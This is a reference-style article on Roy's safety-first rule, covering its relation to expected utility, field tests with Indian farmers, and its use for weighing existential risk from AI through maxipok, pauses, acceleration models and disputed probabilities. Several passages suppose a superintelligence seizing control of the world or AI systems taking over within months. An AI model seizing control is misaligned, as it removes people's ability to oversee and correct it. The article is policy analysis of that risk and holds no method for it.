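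Without a limit on borrowing, an investor who is behind will borrow more and more as the deadline approaches, because under this criterion missing the goal by a little is as bad as losing everything. In theory he can lose no more than he started with, but only if he adjusts his holdings continuously. Krabichler and Wunsch warn that because he can't do this in practice, his losses could be arbitrarily large.

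Krabichler and Wunsch show that, in their setting, minimizing the average amount by which he misses the goal leads to exactly the same strategy. An average treats one miss of 100 as no worse than two equally likely misses of 50, so it gives him no reason to avoid concentrating his losses in a few terrible outcomes. To change the strategy, he has to penalize large misses more than proportionally, for instance by minimizing the average squared miss. The buffered probability does not help here either, because at d = 12 it is 100% for A, B and C.

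Gambling can still be the right choice when all outcomes below d are about equally bad. Arzac argues that people below a minimum standard of living may do better to take risks than to stay where they are, and supports this with research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors. Few pension funds are in that position, since their members would much rather receive 90% of their pensions than nothing. When every option is more likely than not to fall below d, it is worth asking whether a lower level matters more.

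### Gains above d and the relation to expected utility

It is tempting to conclude that a rule which ignores gains above d must conflict with expected utility theory. In fact Roy's rule is a special case of it. Give every outcome at or above d a utility of 1 and every outcome below it a utility of 0. The expected utility of an option is then

1 × P(W ≥ d) + 0 × P(W < d) = 1 − P(W < d),

which is highest for the option least likely to end in disaster. Somebody who follows Roy's rule therefore satisfies all the axioms of the theory. What critics can fairly object to is the shape of the utility function, since hardly anybody is indifferent between just avoiding ruin and becoming rich.

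Levy and Sarnat (1972) subtitled *Safety First* "An Expected Utility Principle". A published reply, *Comment* (1974), emphasizes the difference in purpose between the two approaches. Markowitz's investor maximizes expected utility, while Roy's tries to survive, although both diversify. The two views are compatible because an investor can assign utility only to survival.

Telser's rule does conflict with the theory, as the economist Karl Borch observed before Arzac did. The *continuity* axiom implies that a sufficiently small chance of a terrible outcome should not reverse a clear preference. If two options both have a 5% chance of disaster and their means are 100 and 80, an investor whose limit is α = 5% prefers the first. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin to the first option puts its risk just over the limit, so he switches to the second. He would switch however small the added chance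 was.

The *independence* axiom requires that if an investor prefers one option to another, he should still prefer it after mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions. Suppose one option has a 4% risk and a mean of 80, while another has a 6% risk and a mean of 120. With a risk limit of α = 5%, the investor must choose the first. Now let a coin toss decide whether he gets his chosen option or a perfectly safe one with a mean of 50. The risks fall to 2% and 3%, both within the limit, and the means become 65 and 85, so he now chooses the second, which violates the axiom. Lexicographic safety-first has the same two problems, because it treats every risk up to α as equal.

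Markowitz's penalty formula, E(W) − k × P(W < d), avoids both problems because it subtracts a penalty for the chance of disaster instead of capping that chance. Its utility function equals W at or above d and W − k below it, so it rises steadily except for a jump of k at d. Each percentage point of disaster risk lowers the score as much as a drop of k/100 in the mean. At d = 0, A's mean is 4 lower than B's and its disaster risk is 3.9 percentage points lower, so A is the better choice if k is above about 103. As k grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of Roy's rule.

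Arzac shows that if such an investor's wealth is at or above d, he never accepts a fair bet (one with an average gain of zero) that carries any chance of ruin. But he always puts at least a little money into an asset with a positive expected gain, which seems sensible.

The formula counts gains, but it doesn't solve the problem with the bonds. Both choices lose 4 on average, so if any loss counts as a disaster, the single bond scores higher for every positive k. An investor who wants to avoid that result needs a utility function that falls more and more steeply as losses grow.

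### Whether people follow the rule

Roy offered his rule as advice, which can be good even if nobody follows it. But economists have also used safety-first rules to predict behaviour, partly because they considered them simpler and more realistic than expected utility. Binswanger tested such predictions in an experiment with 330 randomly selected people in six villages in Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh, India.

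Each participant chose one of eight options, and a coin toss then determined the payment. At the highest stakes actually paid, the safest option gave 50 rupees for certain, the next safest gave 45 or 95, and the riskiest gave 200 or nothing. The riskiest option paid more on average than an unskilled worker typically earned in a month. A subgroup of 118 household heads played at these stakes, after earlier rounds with amounts a hundredth or a tenth as large.

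Binswanger did not know what sum each person was aiming for, so he inferred it from the choices at the lowest stakes. Fewer than 8% of people chose either of the two safest options there. If people were following Roy's rule, most must have been aiming for between 0.50 and 2 rupees, since any other target would have led to more cautious choices. At the highest stakes, all seven options other than the riskiest were certain to pay at least 2 rupees, so people following the rule would have had no reason to prefer one of the seven over another. If they had picked among the seven at random, about 28.5% would have taken one of the two safest, but only 7.6% did.

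The assumption of random choice is weak, because people who see several options as equally safe may well take the most profitable. Lexicographic safety-first predicts that they will, but nearly 80% of the household heads chose options with lower averages than the most profitable ones. Kataoka's rule did no better, since for any α below 50% it selects the guaranteed 50 rupees, which at most 2.5% of people chose.

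A more serious difficulty is that these tests assume a target for winnings in the game. Nobody's survival depends on money from one source, so a safety-first target ought to apply to total income. Binswanger concedes that the experiment doesn't refute Roy's or Kataoka's rule if people count all their income, but only because the rules then predict nothing without more data on each person. If the target is the cost of basic subsistence, Roy's rule predicts that some poor people should take large risks at low stakes while richer people play safe. But richer villagers tended to take more risk. Lexicographic rules also fail when total income counts, because they imply that people should take more risk as the stakes rise, and almost everyone whose choices changed took less risk.

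Roumasset objects that gambling experiments are unrelated to farmers' experience, and prefers thresholds like those from his risk sensitivity index. He also complains that researchers measure attitudes with hypothetical gambles, which is unfair to Binswanger, whose tests used only the rounds with real payments. Binswanger also found that people who were more cautious in the games made more conservative decisions about things like fertilizer and irrigation. But no option in the games paid less than zero. Binswanger replies that people who received the money a day early, and had to bring it back to play, made much the same choices. That is reasonable evidence about small losses, but risking money received the day before is very different from risking a farm.

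## Using the rule for existential risk from AI

An *existential catastrophe* is either premature human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, for example by a global dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. An investor who loses half his savings can earn some of them back, but nobody could recover from an existential catastrophe. Expected value is easiest to defend as a guide for someone who faces many similar gambles, because gains and losses then tend to average out. They can't average out if the first loss rules out any further gambles. Extinction is also a natural place to set the disaster level d, whereas most financial decisions have no natural threshold. These are reasons to give catastrophe great weight, but they don't prove that nothing else counts, since an expected-utility calculation can also attach an enormous loss to extinction.

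Nick Bostrom's *maxipok* rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If d marks the boundary between catastrophe and everything better, the probability of an OK outcome is 1 − P(W < d), so maxipok and Roy's rule select the same option. The writers on AI discussed below do not name Roy, and the comparison is this reference's own. Bostrom called maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion".

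The safety-first ratio doesn't help here, because nobody can estimate the mean and standard deviation of humanity's future. Anyone applying the rule has to directly estimate the chance of catastrophe under each option.

### Defining the catastrophe

Humanity will go extinct eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If extinction at any date counted as the disaster, every option would have a 100% chance of disaster, so Roy's rule could not rank them. The definition of disaster has to specify premature extinction and also cover some futures in which people survive. For example, MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that takes control of the world and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans as humans have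 conserved giant pandas.

Smaller permanent losses are harder to classify. MacAskill and Assadi compare any action with a baseline in which the decision-maker does nothing useful. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe under the baseline and K₀ the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, and let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities under the action. If a catastrophic future is worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

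(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

They call the first term the action's *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*. Maxipok takes account only of the first.

In their example, terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If V is the value of the future without a world government, the existential impact is 0.01V and the trajectory impact is −0.05V. Under maxipok, governments should form the world government, even though its expected value is 0.95V and the status quo's is 0.99V. Given the 5% loss in value, a world government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

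If the world government made the future 95% less valuable, it would presumably count as an existential catastrophe itself, and maxipok would reject it. The recommendation reverses somewhere between 5% and 95%, but the word "drastic" is too vague to settle where. So d is less precise than it seemed when extinction was the only disaster.

Maxipok would still be reliable if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, because it would then be roughly accurate to treat all outcomes above d as equally good. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom had similarly written that the concept of existential risk is less useful when plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

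One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization would gradually discover what is valuable and converge on it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilizations would come close to reaching. But suffering seems to have no matching limit, so futures could still vary widely in how bad they are. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about a third possibility, that the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than almost all other likely uses. Even if this is true, different groups could divide up space, and the future's value would then depend on how much of it went to the groups that used it well. This seems the strongest of their objections, although with a great many groups the average might be very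 hard for anyone today to influence.

Defenders of maxipok reply that a counterexample can't refute a heuristic, which should be judged by how often it leads to good choices compared with other heuristics people could follow. They add that most permanent changes with predictable effects may be so damaging that they count as catastrophes anyway, and that rival governments can agree more easily to avoid ending the world than on what kind of world to build. This is a persuasive defence of using maxipok in ordinary cases, but not in a decision like the one about world government, where the side effects are permanent and known in advance. In that case it is better to estimate both terms of the formula.

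### Delay and acceleration

Roy's rule compares options by their chance of disaster, so even a high chance of catastrophe from building AI has to be weighed against the chance of catastrophe from not building it. Delay leaves the world exposed to risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and some of the postponed technology might reduce those risks.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model how the speed of technological progress affects the total risk of catastrophe. In their simplest version, the chance of catastrophe per year depends only on the level of technology, so the total risk depends on how long the world spends at each level. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 1% risk each year before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 20 years, the total risk is about 18%, and if faster progress shortens it to 10 years, the risk is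 about 10%. Stopping partway through would be the worst choice, because a constant yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe certain. If no safe level exists, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. In a fuller version that includes government policy, growth also reduces risk by making societies richer and so more willing to give up consumption for safety.

The result holds only when all the technologies that affect risk speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. They also consider risks that come from the act of developing a technology, like pulling the trigger in Russian roulette. Acceleration makes these risks arrive sooner without changing their size, while stopping altogether can avoid them. AI looks more like these exceptions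 than like the simple model, at least if research on controlling AI needs time that faster development would not allow. The model is a good reason not to assume that delay is safe, but a weak argument for speeding up AI.

The effect of a real delay is hard to estimate, as a recent case shows. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic delayed it to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and to protect the model from theft. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only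 two to three days. The effect is this small because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Applying Roy's rule requires an estimate of how much an option changes the probability of catastrophe, but this estimate is in days. Two or three days could hardly matter by themselves. Six weeks of security work might matter if it prevented the theft of a dangerous model, but the estimate doesn't include that effect.

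Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They point out that Amodei had earlier written about the benefits of an extra year or two.

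The options also depend on who is choosing. A company can stop its own work but not its competitors'. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic stops alone, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 40%, so under Roy's rule it should continue. This assumes that Anthropic will get there first and that its presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If instead it has an even chance of getting there first, and the added competition raises the risk by 15 percentage points whoever wins, continuing carries a 45% risk, compared with 40% for stopping, so under the rule it should stop. Amodei acknowledges the effect of added competition when he writes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

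A government has more options. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because of AI's benefits. If a pause is infeasible, it is not an option. If it is feasible, then under Roy's rule an authoritarian lead matters only to the extent that it makes a permanent catastrophe more likely, and the lost benefits don't matter.

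### One decision or many

If a developer takes a 1% risk of catastrophe 100 times and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A regulator who applies a 1% limit to each risk separately would approve all 100.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, raises this problem for the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that one should not choose a policy with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. She draws on the philosopher Johanna Thoma's work on cumulative risk. Each new AI system may add very little danger and a good deal of value, so the principle permits it and may even require it, but when applied to the whole series, the principle recommends caution. The principle doesn't determine whether to assess the systems one at a time or together, and Vredenburgh doubts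 that politicians will choose a scope broad enough to lead to a ban.

A fixed probability limit has the same weakness, but it can be adjusted. To keep the total risk of 100 equal and independent steps below 1%, the risk of each step must be no more than about 0.01%. But nobody knows how many steps there will be, and the steps taken by several companies would all count toward the same total.

Applying Roy's rule strictly avoids part of the problem, since the rule has no threshold below which a risk is acceptable and rejects even a 0.01% risk if a safer option exists. But minimizing the risk of each step separately can still increase the total risk. Suppose an experiment carries a 1% risk of disaster and would reduce a later, unavoidable risk from 20% to 5%. Someone who looked only at the first step would refuse the experiment, although it cuts the total risk from 20% to about 6%. The rule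 should therefore apply to whole plans wherever possible.

The 63% figure also depends on the cases being independent. If one hidden fact, such as whether a training method is safe, decides every case, the total may be little more than 1%. The figure could also be too low. Vredenburgh describes risks that accumulate as AI spreads through connected institutions, and compares them to the run-up to a financial crisis, when banks reduced their reserves for decades and the system looked robust until it reached a tipping point. In such a system, a long series of safe steps is poor evidence that the next one will be safe.

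### Whether benefits should count

Maxipok would rule out a cure for every disease if developing it raised the risk of extinction even slightly and did not reduce other existential risks. Two economic arguments show how much the answer changes when, as in Markowitz's penalty formula, the risk of disaster is weighed against the benefits.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk). How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with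 a coefficient γ. With γ = 1 (log utility), it takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three. With γ = 2, it takes only four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on in either case.

Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", so in a second model he calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

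| What AI provides | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% annual growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people soon gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. If AI provides only consumption, giving more weight to future generations also lowers the acceptable risk, which falls to zero in the limit, as under maxipok. If AI also halves the death rate, however, the same change raises the acceptable risk above 90%, since future people would live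 longer too.

Bostrom reached an even more permissive result. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the risk that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

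(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, but Bostrom also considers delay. Suppose the risk is 20% today and would fall to 5% with more research. Under his assumptions about death rates, life expectancy is about 1,120 years with an immediate launch, 1,178 if the research takes five years and 1,045 if it takes ten. Waiting is worthwhile if the research takes five years but not if it takes ten, because too many people would die before the launch. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to reach the threshold of superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

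Bostrom's argument here differs from maxipok, which he also proposed, mostly in whose disaster counts. If the disaster is extinction, Roy's rule favours waiting in both cases, since the risk falls from 20% to 5%. If the disaster is that a person alive today dies before benefiting from superintelligence, the chance is 20% with an immediate launch, 16% after five years and 26% after ten. Roy's rule then gives the same ranking as Bostrom's calculation.

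Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist, whereas maxipok is meant for someone who also cares about future generations. In the post presenting the paper, he says he had planned to analyse timing from that broader perspective too, but left it for later work that "might never get done". In the discussion of the post, he told a critic, who worried that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, that he would not endorse the narrower perspective all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström did read the paper as a case for acceleration, and in *full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom's caveats make the paper a poor basis for policy on its own, but the deaths that a delay would cause still count against delaying, and maxipok ignores them unless they affect humanity's long-term prospects.

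### Fixed limits on risk

A regulator can follow Telser's rule by setting a limit α on the risk of catastrophe, which lets it weigh benefits without assigning a value to extinction. *Affirmative safety* (2024) similarly argues that developers of advanced AI should have to show that they keep risks below an acceptable level, as manufacturers do in other high-risk industries. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would destroy an airliner should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

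Limits anywhere near this strict would rule out every gamble in Jones's table. Society has no obvious reason to accept a higher chance of losing everyone than of losing one aircraft. But aviation regulators can draw on millions of flights and tests of individual parts, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. If the developer must prove that the risk is below one in a million and no accepted method can measure risks that small, the limit is in effect a ban. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment, though he would still give government the power to block dangerous models. He prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure.

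The regulator must also decide whether the limit covers humanity's total risk or only the risk that AI adds. If the total exceeds α with or without AI, lexicographic safety-first gives the same answer as maxipok.

### When the probabilities are in dispute

Estimates of the danger are subjective and vary widely. Dearnaley reports that Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 15–25%. The essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defends a figure above 35%, and Bostrom says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, regard doom as almost certain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

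Part of the spread comes from how people build such estimates. The essay's estimate combines the probabilities of six assumptions that together imply catastrophe. If each has an 85% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 38%. At 75% each it is 18%, and at 95% it is 74%. People who disagree modestly about each assumption can therefore disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe.

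Roy's rule is less sensitive than its rivals to disagreement about the probability of catastrophe because it only requires ranking the options by risk. Suppose that a security measure would prevent a tenth of all catastrophes. It would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.9% on an optimist's estimate and from 50% to 45% on a pessimist's, so both would choose it under Roy's rule. Under Telser's rule with α = 10%, the optimist would find the risk acceptable with or without the measure, and the pessimist would find it unacceptable either way. Under Jones's approach, they could disagree about whether the measure was worth its cost.

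The rule is more vulnerable when people disagree about the direction of an effect. A pessimist might think a pause would cut the risk from 50% to 30%, while an optimist thinks it would raise the risk from 2% to 3% by letting a less careful developer take the lead. A government unsure whom to believe can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. The pause then has the lower average risk if the pessimist has more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being right. This threshold is low because the pessimist's figures leave more risk to remove.

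This could reward exaggeration, since anyone can gain influence by claiming a larger effect. It helps to ask for the risk under each option and why the two risks differ, which a single overall probability of doom does not show. Amodei makes a related point when he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A six-week delay may change the risk too little for anyone to say with confidence whether it raises or lowers it. Roy's rule would still mean choosing the option that seemed safer, however great the drawbacks of delay.
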